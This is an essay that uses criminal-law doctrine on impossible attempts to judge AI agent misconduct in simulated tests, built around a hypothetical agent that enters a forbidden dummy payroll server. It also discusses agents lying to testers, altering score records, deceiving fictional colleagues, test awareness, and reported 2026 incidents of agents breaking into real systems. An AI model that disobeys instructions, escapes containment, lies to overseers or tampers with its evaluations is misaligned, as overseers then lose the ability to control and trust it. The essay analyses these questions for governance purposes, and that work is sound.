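# Impossible attempts and AI misconduct in simulated environments

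## Attempts, red lines and simulated tests

In criminal law, an attempt is conduct that is aimed at committing an offence and goes beyond mere preparation. Courts can punish it even if the offence was never completed. An impossible attempt is one that could not have succeeded because of a fact or a rule the actor did not know. Examples are a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket and a traveller who smuggles snuff, believing it is a drug. Lawyers long disagreed about whether such people had committed any crime. A similar dispute now arises in artificial intelligence, because developers test AI models in settings where the servers, the money or the people are fake, and the models sometimes try to do things there that their instructions forbid.

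In a hypothetical test, a developer asks an AI system to reconcile a month of staff expenses, allowing it to use the finance folders but telling it to stay off the payroll server. Partway through, the system works out that a figure it needs is probably on that server and tries to enter. The server is a dummy that testers set up to see what the system would do. It holds no salaries, and the staff are fictional too. The testers' logs record the instruction and the attempt, but they do not establish whether the system believed the server was real.

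### The parts of a crime

Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a prosecutor must generally prove a wrongful act (actus reus) and a culpable state of mind (mens rea), such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Some crimes also require a result, such as a death in the case of murder. Perjury does not, so a witness who lies under oath is guilty even if nobody believes the lie.

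In the payroll case, the act is clear, but the result is missing because nobody's salary was exposed. The system's state of mind is harder to establish. According to Just Security, most ordinary American statutes require that the defendant knew the facts that made the conduct criminal, but not that the conduct was unlawful. A smaller group, including those on export controls, also requires that the defendant knew the act broke the law. Here, the instruction to stay off the server is good evidence that the system knew the rule, but no evidence about whether it believed the salaries were real.

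A person can be guilty of an attempt without causing the intended harm, so the charge depends more on state of mind. The prosecutor ordinarily has to show that the defendant intended the complete offence. The reasons for punishing attempts usually lead to the same conclusion. A gunman who misses is as ready to kill as one who hits, and he may try again. Police also need to be able to make an arrest before anyone is harmed. But suppose someone who intends to kill stirs sugar into a cup of tea, believing the sugar is arsenic. Subjectivists base liability on what the actor intended and believed, so they see an attempted murder. Objectivists also require the act itself to be dangerous or visibly wrongful, and stirring sugar into tea is neither. The German penal code punishes some attempts that endangered nobody, and German scholars still dispute what justifies this.

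An agent that only looks up where the payroll server is has at most prepared to enter it, while one that tries to enter has gone further. In English law, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to the offence, and no court has found a formula that settles every case.

### Why developers test with dummies

The system in the payroll case is an AI agent, meaning an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or email. It may be able to open a payroll file, not just describe one as a chatbot can. The agent works inside a sandbox, a sealed computing environment meant to keep what happens inside from affecting anything outside. The environment is also simulated, which means it is a test with invented targets, people or consequences.

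A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, while a simulation replaces real things with fake ones, and testers can use either without the other. They can run real software inside a sandbox, or build an imaginary company on a machine with a live internet connection. The payroll case assumes both, so the server is fake and nothing the agent does can reach a real one. That assumption has to be explicit because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had got into real systems. The policy researcher Darryl Slabe recounts these disclosures in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026).

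Testing whether an agent would enter a forbidden payroll server requires giving it the chance, and using a real server would put real people's records at risk. OpenAI gives the general reason for such precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It cannot yet rely fully on alignment, meaning the match between what a model pursues and what its makers want, so during research it relies heavily on security and sandboxing to restrict what models can access and do. The company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment to test whether it holds.

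Those agents and the payroll agent may outwardly do much the same thing, but OpenAI asked for the breakout, whereas the payroll testers forbade the entry. A log that records only the action would not show this difference. This is one reason to draw on the reasoning of criminal lawyers, who are used to asking what an act meant to the person doing it.

Simulated tests are acceptable because they are harmless, but this also makes their findings easy to dispute. A developer can reply that no harm occurred and that none could have. The agent may even have recognised that it was probably in a test, which is called test awareness.

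### Limits on ability and limits on conduct

Developers already attach consequences to test findings, but mostly to findings about ability. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards, whether or not anyone ever misuses that ability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a developer may proceed if the model's abilities fall below the threshold or if adequate safety measures are in place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the threshold as the level at which access to the model would significantly add to what a person who means harm could do with existing tools.

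OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels for cybersecurity. A model rated High needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and the 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI is rewriting the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI rated a model called Astra Critical. According to *Path to Astra*, it did so because Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating is based on Astra's capabilities, so it would apply even if Astra had never tried to access a computer it was told to leave alone. A Critical rating doesn't rule out release. In November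 OpenAI released a second model with that rating, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, as CNA reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

A behavioral red line, by contrast, specifies a kind of conduct by an AI system and a fixed response to it, such as a halt to deployment. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on AI, lists several candidates. One is "No breaking into computer systems", on the ground that unauthorized access violates property rights, threatens privacy and national security and undermines human control. The list covers what an AI system does on its own as well as what a user asks of it, and the proposed response includes automatic shutdown when monitoring detects a violation. In arguing for such lists, Russell told China Daily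 (2025) that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what safe means, but people can write down some things that they definitely do not want.

The payroll agent tried to do one of them, but whether an attempt crosses a red line depends on how the line is drafted. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends defining what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then working through cases to narrow the grey area between them. The article argues that a ban on self-replication is fairly easy to define because copying is an identifiable action. A ban on seeking power is much harder, since it might cover an agent that gathers extra computing resources for a harmless task. Entering a server against instructions looks like one of the easier cases, because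 the instruction sets the boundary and the log shows whether the agent crossed it, but trying to enter a server that never existed falls in the grey area.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which participants disagreed about whether red lines for AI systems that do AI research are wise. One said that the more concrete a line becomes, the further it drifts from the danger that prompted it. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Both remarks apply to the payroll case. A crude rule against entering forbidden servers would catch the agent without anyone having to guess its beliefs, but it would treat an empty dummy system the same as a live payroll system.

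The term "red line" can be misleading because it sometimes means a capability threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that an earlier version of the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used the term for abilities that would be too risky under the company's existing safeguards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that current thresholds are largely qualitative, based on capability, or both. A rule that would stop a deployment because of what the payroll agent did is therefore still mostly a proposal.

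The existing rules do cover propensity, meaning how likely a system is to do something when it has the chance, but only marginally. In a section on undermining safeguards, OpenAI includes a model's "ability and propensity" to deceive or to sabotage the controls on it. If a model with a High or Critical rating shows either, the company's case for its safeguards must still hold up. The payroll test is better suited to measuring propensity than ability. A dummy server may be much easier or much harder to enter than a real one, so the attempt is weak evidence of what the agent could achieve. It is better evidence of what the agent will try, provided that the agent believed the server was real.

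### Warning, restriction and blame

A finding that an agent tried to enter a forbidden server can serve as a warning, trigger a restriction, or support blame, and each use needs different evidence.

A warning needs the least evidence. It can rest on a single odd run that nobody yet understands, because a false alarm does little harm beyond taking up some attention. In September 2026 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. Russell also used test results as a warning when he told a conference in Paris that they were producing "flashing warning signals" for policymakers, as The Star reported in *AI triggering 'flashing warning signals', researcher says* (2026). *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposes building the warning into the rules as a "yellow line", a level of ability below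 the red line. Systems that cross the yellow line would need more rigorous checks.

Restricting a model burdens its developer, so the evidence must be strong enough to justify the restriction. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) names two developments that made stronger monitoring and containment urgent: a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence of Astra's abilities. OpenAI has since held back a further model, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it works to meet its own safety standards. None of these measures depended on showing that a model intended harm, just as aviation regulators ground an aircraft type because of what it is likely to do next.

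Blame is a judgment that the conduct was wrong and that somebody must answer for it. Slabe thinks reporting rules may reveal more of what happened, but that only criminal law can mark it as wrongful. To support blame, a finding must identify somebody who had a duty and a state of mind, and the payroll case has few candidates.

### Why nobody can charge the agent

AI systems are not legal persons, so no court can try or convict one. Slabe writes that a human who broke into Hugging Face as the agents did would have committed a series of offences, yet the agents' conduct was "unreachable in law". Prosecutors look for a person to charge instead. Just Security recounts that after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. No one in the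 payroll case is in a comparable position, because the testers wanted to see what the agent would do and made sure that it could do no damage.

Companies can commit crimes, but usually through people. American law holds a corporation responsible for what its employees do within their jobs and for its benefit, while English law holds it responsible for offences a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. Both tests require a person with a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would treat the AI system as an employee and infer the company's state of mind from patterns of injurious conduct. Slabe prefers a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, with a defence for companies that took reasonable precautions. This offence would not attribute knowledge or intention to the system. But it would require harm above a statutory threshold, so it would not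 cover the payroll agent's conduct, which harmed nobody.

This section therefore uses criminal law as a source of reasoning about conduct, not as law that binds the agent. Courts have often had to decide what a failed act reveals about the person who tried it and how much the failure should count in that person's favour. Arguments about danger and about what someone is likely to do next apply to an AI agent with little change, but arguments about what an offender deserves are much harder to apply, because halting deployment is not a punishment and it is far from clear that a model can deserve one.

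The payroll agent tried to enter a server that its instructions put off limits, but the server held no real payroll. The World Economic Forum piece's criteria for a good red line conflict on whether it matters that the act could not have succeeded. A line should apply consistently across contexts, which would seem to include tests, but violations should also amount to severe harms, and entering a dummy server cannot cause severe harm. Criminal lawyers usually begin by asking why the act could not succeed. The actor may have been wrong about a fact, like a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket, or wrong in thinking that any rule forbade the act.

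## Kinds of impossible attempt, and which ones arise in a simulation

In every kind of impossible attempt, the actor believes the conduct is worse than it is. Open Casebook's *Exercises*, a set of teaching materials for law students, gives the example of a buyer who pays for white powder that he thinks is cocaine but is actually baking soda. The buyer never possessed a drug but can still be guilty of attempted possession. A dealer who sells drugs close to a school, thinking the school is further away, makes the opposite mistake. He has done what the law forbids, and his only argument is about what he knew. An AI agent that enters a real payroll server, thinking it is a dummy, makes the same mistake as the dealer, so it has not made an impossible attempt.

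### Four kinds of mistake

In factual impossibility, the intended act is a crime, but a fact unknown to the actor prevents it. *Defense*, a textbook treatment of the subject, gives examples including a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket, an attacker who fires into the bed where the victim usually sleeps, and someone who pulls the trigger of an unloaded gun. In each case the crime would have happened if the facts had been as the actor believed. American courts have not accepted this as a defence, because a person who picks the wrong victim or a faulty weapon is no less culpable and no less dangerous. The payroll case in its original form belongs here, because the agent goes after salary figures on a server that holds none.

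Hybrid impossibility is a mistake about a fact that determines the act's legal status. The best-known case is *People v Jaffe*, decided in New York in 1906. *Impossibility in Criminal Attempts* (Enker 1969) recounts the facts. Police caught a thief who had arranged to deliver stolen goods to Jaffe, and they recovered the goods. The thief then made the delivery with the owner's consent. By then the goods no longer counted as stolen, so Jaffe had not received stolen goods, and the court held that he had not attempted to either. Unlike a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket, Jaffe got what he came for, and his only mistake was believing the goods were still stolen.

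The payroll case becomes a hybrid if the server is real and an administrator has given the agent permission to use it, but the message has not reached the agent. The agent enters, reads the figures it wanted and believes it has broken its instructions. *R v Miller*, an English case of 1965, is similar. Some men asked a lorry driver to let them steal his load. The driver told his employer, who had him drive to the meeting place and help them unload. The taking was not theft, because the owner had agreed to it, but the court held that the men could be guilty of attempted theft. The House of Lords disapproved of that decision in *Haughton v Smith* (1973), a case about corned beef that police had recovered from thieves.

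Pure legal impossibility arises when the actor believes that an act is forbidden but no rule forbids it. Levy, in *It's Not Too Difficult* (2014), borrows an example from the philosopher Antony Duff, in which a repentant adulterer walks into a British police station to give herself up. The officers would send her home, because adultery is not a crime in Britain. Unlike Jaffe, who knew the law but was wrong about the goods, she knows all the facts and is wrong about the law. Levy would always acquit her under the principle of legality, which bars the state from punishing an act that was not a crime at the time. Enker finds it odd that such a basic point needs a special doctrine.

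Levy thinks that people more often misjudge the scope of a real law than invent a law. His example is a man who sticks out his tongue at strangers and believes that the insult counts as assault. An AI agent working from a short written instruction could easily make the same sort of mistake. The payroll agent is allowed to use the finance folders. If it opens last year's expense reports there, wrongly believing that the ban on the payroll server covers them, it has broken no instruction.

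An attempt is inherently impossible if a reasonable person would see the method as completely inappropriate to the goal. In *Commonwealth v Johnson* (1933), a Pennsylvania judge imagined a voodoo doctor who sincerely believed that his curse would kill, and could not conceive of an American court upholding a conviction for attempted murder. According to *Defense*, this is a poor example, since a victim who believes in voodoo might die of fright. A better one is an attempt to sink a battleship with a pop-gun. This differs from reaching into an empty pocket to steal, because the pickpocket's method would work on another pocket. A comparable case for an AI agent would be writing in its private notes that the payroll server is now open and expecting this to unlock the server.

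An attempt in a simulation should count as inherently impossible only if its method could not work on a real server of the same sort. A borrowed password might work there, while writing a sentence in private notes could not. Read literally, the category would cover every attempt on a dummy server, because no method can extract real salaries from one.

Objectivists can easily excuse the attacker with a pop-gun, because nobody watching would be alarmed. Subjectivists find this harder, since the attacker has the same aim as any other and may find a better method. That worry may be stronger for AI agents, because a developer can replace a model with a more capable one that may have the same aim.

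### Why the factual and hybrid kinds blur

In *State v Guffey* (1953), a Missouri court reversed the convictions of hunters who had shot at a dummy deer out of season. The court reasoned that shooting a dummy was no offence, which made the case one of legal impossibility. But one could equally say that the hunters tried to kill a live deer and failed because the deer was fake, which would make it a case of factual impossibility, like the pickpocket's. The same evidence fits both descriptions, but the choice between them decided the case because older American law accepted legal impossibility as a defence but not factual impossibility.

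Nearly any example can be redescribed in this way. The pickpocket tried to steal a wallet, but he also put his hand into an empty pocket, which is not theft. *Defense* compares an attacker who fires into an empty bed with one who fires into a bed where the victim has just died of a heart attack. Judges have said in passing that shooting the corpse is not attempted murder, while shooting the empty bed almost certainly is. In *People v Rojas* (1961), on facts much like Jaffe's, the Supreme Court of California held the defendants guilty of attempting to receive stolen goods, though not of receiving them. It saw no reason why they should escape liability for the attempt because the police had recovered the goods first.

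Robbins, another legal scholar, finds that courts and commentators disagree mainly about these cases of mixed fact and law. *Defense* concludes that no principle separates hybrid from factual impossibility, and that lawyers may as well merge them. Levy goes further and denies that hybrid impossibility exists. His test is whether the actor misunderstood the rule or understood it and got something else wrong. In one of his examples, adapted from the legal theorist Larry Alexander, hunting is legal when a green flag flies and illegal when a red one does. A colour-blind hunter mistakes green for red and goes hunting, sure that he is breaking the law. He is wrong about how the law applies, but only because he is wrong about the flag's colour. Levy counts this as a factual mistake, and on his test Jaffe and the deer hunters were guilty too.

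Suppose two AI agents open the same expenses server, which both are allowed to use, and both believe they are disobeying. One has mistaken it for the payroll server, which is banned. The other knows which server it is but wrongly thinks the ban covers it. Levy would say that only the first agent attempted to disobey.

Westen (2008), in *Impossibility Attempts*, doubts that judgments of blame divide so neatly, because people find some mistakes of law as blameworthy as mistakes of fact. He thinks those judgments depend on whether informed citizens believe the person would have committed the offence in other circumstances that the citizens fear could have arisen. The agent that confused the servers gives its developer an obvious reason to fear for the real payroll. The agent that misread the ban may also give its developer reason to fear, since it went ahead when it thought it had been told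 to stop.

Levy replies that someone who would break a purely imaginary law has not shown a readiness to break a real one. This is persuasive about the adulterer, whose affair does not affect her respect for the law against theft. It is less persuasive about an agent, because the developer wants to measure whether the agent follows instructions, and overriding an imagined instruction reveals something about how it treats instructions. The developer still has no breach to record but does have a reason to investigate further.

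Enker treats cases like Jaffe's separately because they raise a problem of evidence. He retells the story of Lady Eldon, who hid what she took to be French lace in a pocket of her coach to avoid paying duty. A customs officer found it, but it was cheap English lace on which no duty was due. Most modern writers would convict her of attempted smuggling if it were proved that she thought duty was owed. Enker asks how anyone could know that she thought so. If duty had been owed, she would have had a motive for hiding the lace, and failing to declare it would itself look suspicious. Without the duty, the evidence shows only that she put some lace in a pocket. When the fact that would make an act criminal is missing, much of the proof of criminal intent is missing too.

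This is a practical reason to distinguish a dummy server from one the agent was in fact allowed to use. With a dummy server, the log still shows that the agent entered despite a prohibition. If an administrator had granted access, the log shows only a permitted entry, and any case against the agent would have to rest on its stated reasoning. The two cases can overlap, however. Testers own their dummy server and left it for the agent to find, so one might say, as in *Miller*, that the owner consented to the entry.

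### Justice Turner's six ways of falling short

The distinctions so far concern why success was out of reach. A wider classification, covering attempts that fail for any reason, comes from *The Queen v Donnelly* (1970), in which the New Zealand Court of Appeal considered a charge of receiving stolen property that the police had already recovered. Justice Turner listed six ways in which a person who sets out to commit a crime may fall short:

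1. He changes his mind before doing anything that would count as an attempt.
2. He changes his mind, but only after he has gone that far.
3. Somebody or something stops him, as when a police officer interrupts a burglar who is forcing a window.
4. He fails through ineptitude or poor equipment, such as a crowbar too weak for the window.
5. The crime is physically impossible by any means. A thief comes for a particular diamond ring, and the owner has moved it to the bank.
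6. He does everything he planned, and what he has done turns out not to be a crime.

In the leading judgment in *Haughton v Smith*, Lord Hailsham quoted the list and preferred it to the lower court's two-part scheme. He thought that a person who changes his mind late has clearly made an attempt, unlike one who changes it early. In his view, a person who is interrupted or has poor equipment can usually be punished for an attempt if he got close enough to the crime. Lord Hailsham thought that English law at the time generally did not punish the thief who comes for the missing ring, or the person who completes his plan when the plan is not a crime. Justice Turner would have convicted the ring thief, but under a New Zealand statute that punished attempts whether or not success was possible.

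An agent can abandon a plan whether its target is real or fake, so changes of mind have little to do with simulation. Simulation does not explain interruptions either. If an agent tries to reach a real company's server and the sandbox blocks it, the agent has made an ordinary attempt on a real target. The attempt could have succeeded with a weaker barrier, so the developer cannot reply that nothing was ever at stake. Failure through poor method usually reflects the agent's limits, although testers can cause it by giving a dummy target a stronger lock than the real one has.

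The missing ring and the completed plan are the cases that a simulation creates, and which one occurs depends on how the testers build it. If the dummy server is empty, the agent is like the thief who finds the ring gone. If the testers have filled it with invented names and salaries, the agent can open the file, copy the figure it wanted and finish its expense report. It has then done everything it set out to do without exposing anybody's pay, like the person whose completed plan was no crime.

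The more convincing the simulation, the closer the agent's conduct comes to the case in which Lord Hailsham was surest that there was no attempt. But a convincing test also gives better evidence of misconduct, because the agent carries out its whole plan and the testers can see what it did with the figures. It would be strange if better evidence made the misconduct count for less. Lord Hailsham did not treat the border between the two cases as firm. He discussed *R v Curbishley*, an earlier prosecution for attempting to handle stolen goods that the police had already taken away. He placed it with the completed plans but said that, if he was wrong, it belonged with the missing ring.

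### Misconduct that is complete inside a simulation

Part of an AI's misconduct in a simulation may be a completed act rather than an attempt, and comparing it with impossible attempts can hide this. In *R v M'Pherson* (1857), a man broke into a house to steal goods that somebody else had already taken. The court quashed his conviction for attempted theft. But he had completed the break-in, and Viscount Dilhorne, one of the judges in *Haughton v Smith*, presumed that a charge of breaking and entering with intent to steal could have succeeded.

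The payroll agent's conduct divides in the same way. A real developer told the agent to stay off a particular server, so if the agent got in, it disobeyed, even though the salaries were invented. Only the further harm of exposing somebody's pay was impossible.

The same reasoning covers an agent that lies to the people running the test. Suppose a tester asks the payroll agent whether it tried the server, and it falsely denies having done so. This is a real lie, because the tester and the question are real. As with perjury, the lie is complete even if the tester has the log open and doesn't believe the answer. Similarly, if the agent alters the record from which the testers calculate its result, it has corrupted a real measurement, even though the company in the test is imaginary.

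Lying to an invented person is different from lying to a real person who isn't fooled. In *R v Hensler* (1870), a man wrote a letter full of false claims to get money, and the court convicted him of an attempt although the recipient saw through it. Lord Reid, another of the judges in *Haughton v Smith*, thought this an ordinary attempt, because the recipient might have believed the letter and paid. He said the difficulty about impossibility would have arisen if the man had written to somebody who was dead. An agent that makes up a story to get a password out of a fictional colleague is much like a man writing to somebody dead, because there was never anyone to deceive. This is so even if the testers wrote the colleague's replies, since the agent was not trying to get anything from the testers.

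| What the agent does in the test | What is missing | How to class it |
|---|---|---|
| Enters a dummy payroll server to read salaries | Real salaries | Impossible attempt to expose them (factual) |
| Makes the same entry after the developer has told it to stay off that server | Nothing | Complete disobedience |
| Enters a server it believes is off limits after an administrator has granted it access | A prohibition still in force | Impossible attempt (hybrid) |
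| Opens expense reports that it wrongly thinks its instructions put off limits | Any rule against opening them | Impossible attempt (pure legal), with no instruction broken |
| Writes in its private notes that the server is open, expecting it to unlock | Any method that could work | Impossible attempt (inherent) |
| Lies to an invented colleague to get a password | Anyone to deceive | Impossible attempt to deceive (factual) |
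| Tells the tester that it never tried the server, when it did | Nothing | Complete lie |
| Alters the record from which testers calculate its score | Nothing | Complete tampering |

The wording of an instruction can determine whether an agent has disobeyed it or only attempted to. Suppose that the dummy server refuses the agent entry. If the agent was told "do not enter", it has only attempted to disobey, but if it was told "do not try to enter", it has already disobeyed. Criminal statutes use the same device. In *R v Goodchild* (1846), the offence was giving a woman a noxious substance with intent to cause a miscarriage, so it was no defence that the woman was not pregnant. A developer who wants a clear finding from a simulated test can likewise forbid the attempt as well as the result.

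One could also object, based on the consent in *Miller*, that the disobedience was not complete. The lorry's owner wanted the thieves to go ahead so that they would be caught, and the testers likewise wanted to see what the agent would do, so perhaps the agent did nothing against their will. This is a fair objection to a charge of trespass, which depends on whether the owner agreed to the entry, but a weaker one to a charge of disobedience. The testers never withdrew the instruction, and the agent could not have been relying on a permission it didn't know about.

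Instructions that are part of the fiction are a harder case. Many simulated tests can be set in an imaginary company, where an imaginary manager tells the agent to stay off the payroll server. If the manager is only a character, disobeying the manager looks like another act against an invented victim, like deceiving the colleague. Much depends on whether the real developer has also told the agent, outside the story, to obey whoever holds the manager's position. If so, the agent has broken a real instruction by disobeying a fictional one. If not, the disobedience is an impossible attempt, and how serious it is depends on whether the agent believed the manager was real.

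## How English law came to punish impossible attempts

Between 1973 and 1986, English law changed three times on whether a mistaken belief could turn a harmless act into a criminal attempt. In 1973 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that it generally could not. Parliament passed a statute in 1981 to reverse that result, but the court read the statute narrowly in 1985, then overruled its 1985 decision a year later. The defendants in these cases all wrongly believed that they were dealing in stolen or smuggled goods.

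### The decoy van

In the autumn of 1971 thieves stole a large quantity of corned beef from a firm in Liverpool. Some days later the police noticed an overloaded van heading south, stopped it and found the beef inside. They wanted to catch the people waiting for it, so they removed part of the load, hid two officers in the back, sat another in disguise beside the driver and let the van go on. Roger Smith met it at a motorway service area in Hertfordshire and directed it towards London with the officers still on board. The police later arrested him.

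Smith's conduct would normally have made him guilty of handling stolen goods, an offence that includes dishonestly helping to move or dispose of goods while knowing or believing that they are stolen. But under the Theft Act 1968, goods cease to be stolen once they return to their owner or pass into other lawful possession or custody. The prosecution conceded that the beef had ceased to be stolen when the officers took charge of the van, so it charged Smith with an attempt instead. A jury convicted him, the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction, and the House of Lords dismissed the prosecution's appeal in *Haughton v Smith*.

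The police trap that exposed Smith also made his crime impossible. Testers who give an AI agent a dummy server do much the same, because replacing the real server lets them watch safely but also removes whatever the agent could have harmed. Viscount Dilhorne suggested that the beef might have remained stolen if the police had merely followed the van. Smith's guilt of the full offence may therefore have depended on whether the officers rode in the van or in a car behind it, though he would have behaved the same either way.

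Lord Hailsham drew three propositions from older definitions of attempt. First, intending a crime is different from attempting it. Second, there must be an open act that forms part of a series which, without interruption, would amount to the crime. Third, that act must be closely connected with the crime, because remote preparation does not count. Smith had the intention, and Lord Hailsham did not think the case depended on closeness. Smith's acts failed the second test, because nobody had interrupted his handling of the beef and it still was not a crime. Lord Hailsham thought that if the courts called it an attempt, they would be manufacturing an offence that Parliament had not created.

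Lord Hailsham took the same view of shooting at dummies. He thought a charge of attempted murder would generally fail, though the gunman might be guilty of a firearms offence. One example raised in argument came from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Colonel Moran fires at a wax image of Holmes in a window, believing it to be the detective.

In *Haughton v Smith*, Lord Reid attacked the theory that a person can attempt a crime that cannot happen. Parliament had forbidden handling stolen goods but not goods that used to be stolen, and he could not see how trying to do something permitted could be an offence. He also argued that an attempt has to come close to the crime, and that no act can come close to an impossible crime. Under the theory, a man would be guilty of attempted murder if he stabbed an enemy who seemed to be asleep but was already dead, and Lord Reid thought that the law could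 not be so "asinine". A man would also be guilty of attempted bigamy if he married a woman believing that her husband was alive, when the husband had died the week before.

Lord Reid then asked how the theory would apply if the bridegroom was unsure whether the husband was alive. He might think it highly probable, quite likely or only slightly possible. This is still a hard question for anyone who judges conduct by belief, and it matters for AI agents because a model may only suspect that a server is fake.

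Viscount Dilhorne put the objection most simply when he said that the criminal law punishes conduct, and that a belief cannot turn lawful conduct into a crime. In his view, a man who takes his own umbrella from his club, thinking it belongs to someone else, has neither stolen anything nor attempted to. It made no difference to Dilhorne whether the obstacle was physical, like a missing wallet, or legal, like goods that no longer counted as stolen.

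The judges' reasoning was consistent, but it let off the pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket. An English court had acquitted one in 1864, though later judges declared that decision bad law without giving reasons. Lord Reid admitted that an ordinary person would say at once that the pickpocket was trying to steal, but he said that nobody can steal without stealing something. Lord Hailsham accepted that some villains would go free, but he expected prosecutors to catch most of them with other charges, such as conspiracy or breaking in with intent to steal. Prosecutors had also charged Smith with conspiracy, and Lord Hailsham thought that charge could hardly have failed, but they had dropped it for reasons he could not understand.

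None of the judges claimed that Smith was morally better because the police had reached the beef first. Lord Reid said that a man who stabs a corpse may deserve as much punishment as one who attacks a living person. But he objected to the courts making so radical a change as punishing impossible attempts, which left the question to Parliament.

### Parliament rewrites the offence

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposed in its report No. 102 of 1980 that a person should be liable for an attempt even when the crime could not possibly be committed. Lord Bridge quoted part of its reasoning in the House of Lords' decision in *Regina v Shivpuri* (1986). The Commission recognised that its proposal would cover some odd cases, including the man who tries to steal an umbrella that is already his, but it did not think they justified abandoning the principle.

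The Home Office at first rejected the proposal. It withdrew its objection after a House of Commons committee heard evidence from the Commission and from two professors of criminal law, Glanville Williams and J. C. Smith. Every professor of criminal law in England and Wales except one had signed a letter to *The Times* supporting the Commission. Williams, who had campaigned for the proposal, describes these events in *The Lords and Impossible Attempts, or Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (1986). He thought the Home Office's amendments made the Commission's draft Bill "slightly less pungent" but did not change its effect. Lord Hailsham later regretted the changes because he believed the original draft might have saved a lot of trouble.

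The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* replaced the judge-made offence of attempt with a statutory one. Three subsections of its first section matter here:

- Under subsection (1), a person is guilty of an attempt if, "with intent to commit an offence", he does an act that is more than merely preparatory to it. The offence therefore has two parts, an intention and a sufficiently advanced act.
- Under subsection (2), a person may be guilty of an attempt even though the facts make the offence impossible.
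- Subsection (3) covers the person whose mistake seems to leave him without a criminal intention at all. If he would have had an intent to commit the offence had the facts been as he believed, the court treats him as having had it.

Smith escaped conviction because his series of acts could never have ended in a crime, and subsection (2) removes that defence. A defence lawyer could still argue on the same facts that Smith intended to do something lawful, because he wanted to move a particular load of corned beef and that load was not stolen. Subsection (3) rules out this argument by applying the facts-as-believed test. Smith believed that the beef was stolen, and on that assumption he intended to handle stolen goods.

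The test corrects only for mistakes about facts. The repentant adulterer at the police station is still innocent, because adultery would not be an offence even if every fact were as she believed. Subsection (1) also requires an intent to commit an offence that exists, generally one triable on indictment, the procedure for more serious crimes. An AI agent that misreads the scope of its instructions makes the same kind of mistake as the adulterer, so a rule drafted on the English model would not catch it unless the agent had also mistaken some fact.

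Most lawyers thought this had settled the matter. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote that the Act had eliminated the whole doctrine of impossibility, and Williams reports that the textbooks agreed. In 1982 a Canadian court applied a very similarly worded statute to facts like Smith's.

### The video recorder and the "innocent" act

The House of Lords considered the Act in *Anderton v Ryan* in 1985. Mrs Ryan had a video recorder that she admitted she believed to be stolen, and she refused to say where she got it. No evidence emerged that it was stolen, so the court had to assume that it was not. She was charged with attempting to handle stolen goods. On a plain reading, subsection (3) covers her case, because if the facts had been as she believed, she would have been intentionally handling stolen goods.

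A majority of the House of Lords still acquitted her. Lord Bridge and Lord Roskill gave the reasons, and Lord Bridge quoted the main passages when he returned to the subject in *Shivpuri*. He had written that her purchase, looked at objectively, was "a perfectly proper commercial transaction". He doubted that Parliament had meant to convict someone who completes an "objectively innocent" course of conduct, only because they imagine facts that would make it a crime.

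Lord Bridge gave examples of people the opposite view would convict. One was a man who takes his own umbrella from a stand, meaning to steal somebody else's. Another was an art dealer who sells a painting as a Picasso, believing it is a fake, when it is genuine and the customer gets what he paid for. In such cases, Lord Bridge wrote, "the mind alone is guilty, the act is innocent". He distinguished the pickpocket, because putting a hand into another person's pocket is a guilty act, and subsection (2) only prevents the pickpocket from relying on the pocket being empty.

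The examples show why the argument appealed to the court, since hardly anyone would want the umbrella owner prosecuted. But the distinction has no basis in the words of the Act. It is essentially the argument Viscount Dilhorne made in 1973, and Parliament passed the Act to depart from the 1973 decision. Smith himself would probably have been acquitted again on the majority's reasoning, since apart from his belief he had only helped a van with police aboard on its way.

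Williams was scathing about the decision in Mrs Ryan's case. In *The Lords and Impossible Attempts* he recalled a Victorian judge's remark that a statute should be so precise that a person reading it in bad faith cannot misunderstand it, and he thought the case showed how hard that standard is to meet. Other lawyers had suggested clearer wording, but Williams replied that the existing words were perfectly clear, and that no wording can bind a court that finds the consequences absurd and claims the right to disregard the words. A week before the judgment, he had published a short answer in a legal weekly to the arguments the majority relied on. Lord Edmund-Davies, who dissented, referred to it, but the other judges took no account of it.

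Williams also doubted that better labels could make the distinction work. Hart had separated physical from logical impossibility, but Williams pointed out that the same case can be described as either. Killing a man by stabbing his corpse is physically impossible, and it is also logically impossible because killing means ending a life and a corpse is already dead.

### The suitcase of snuff

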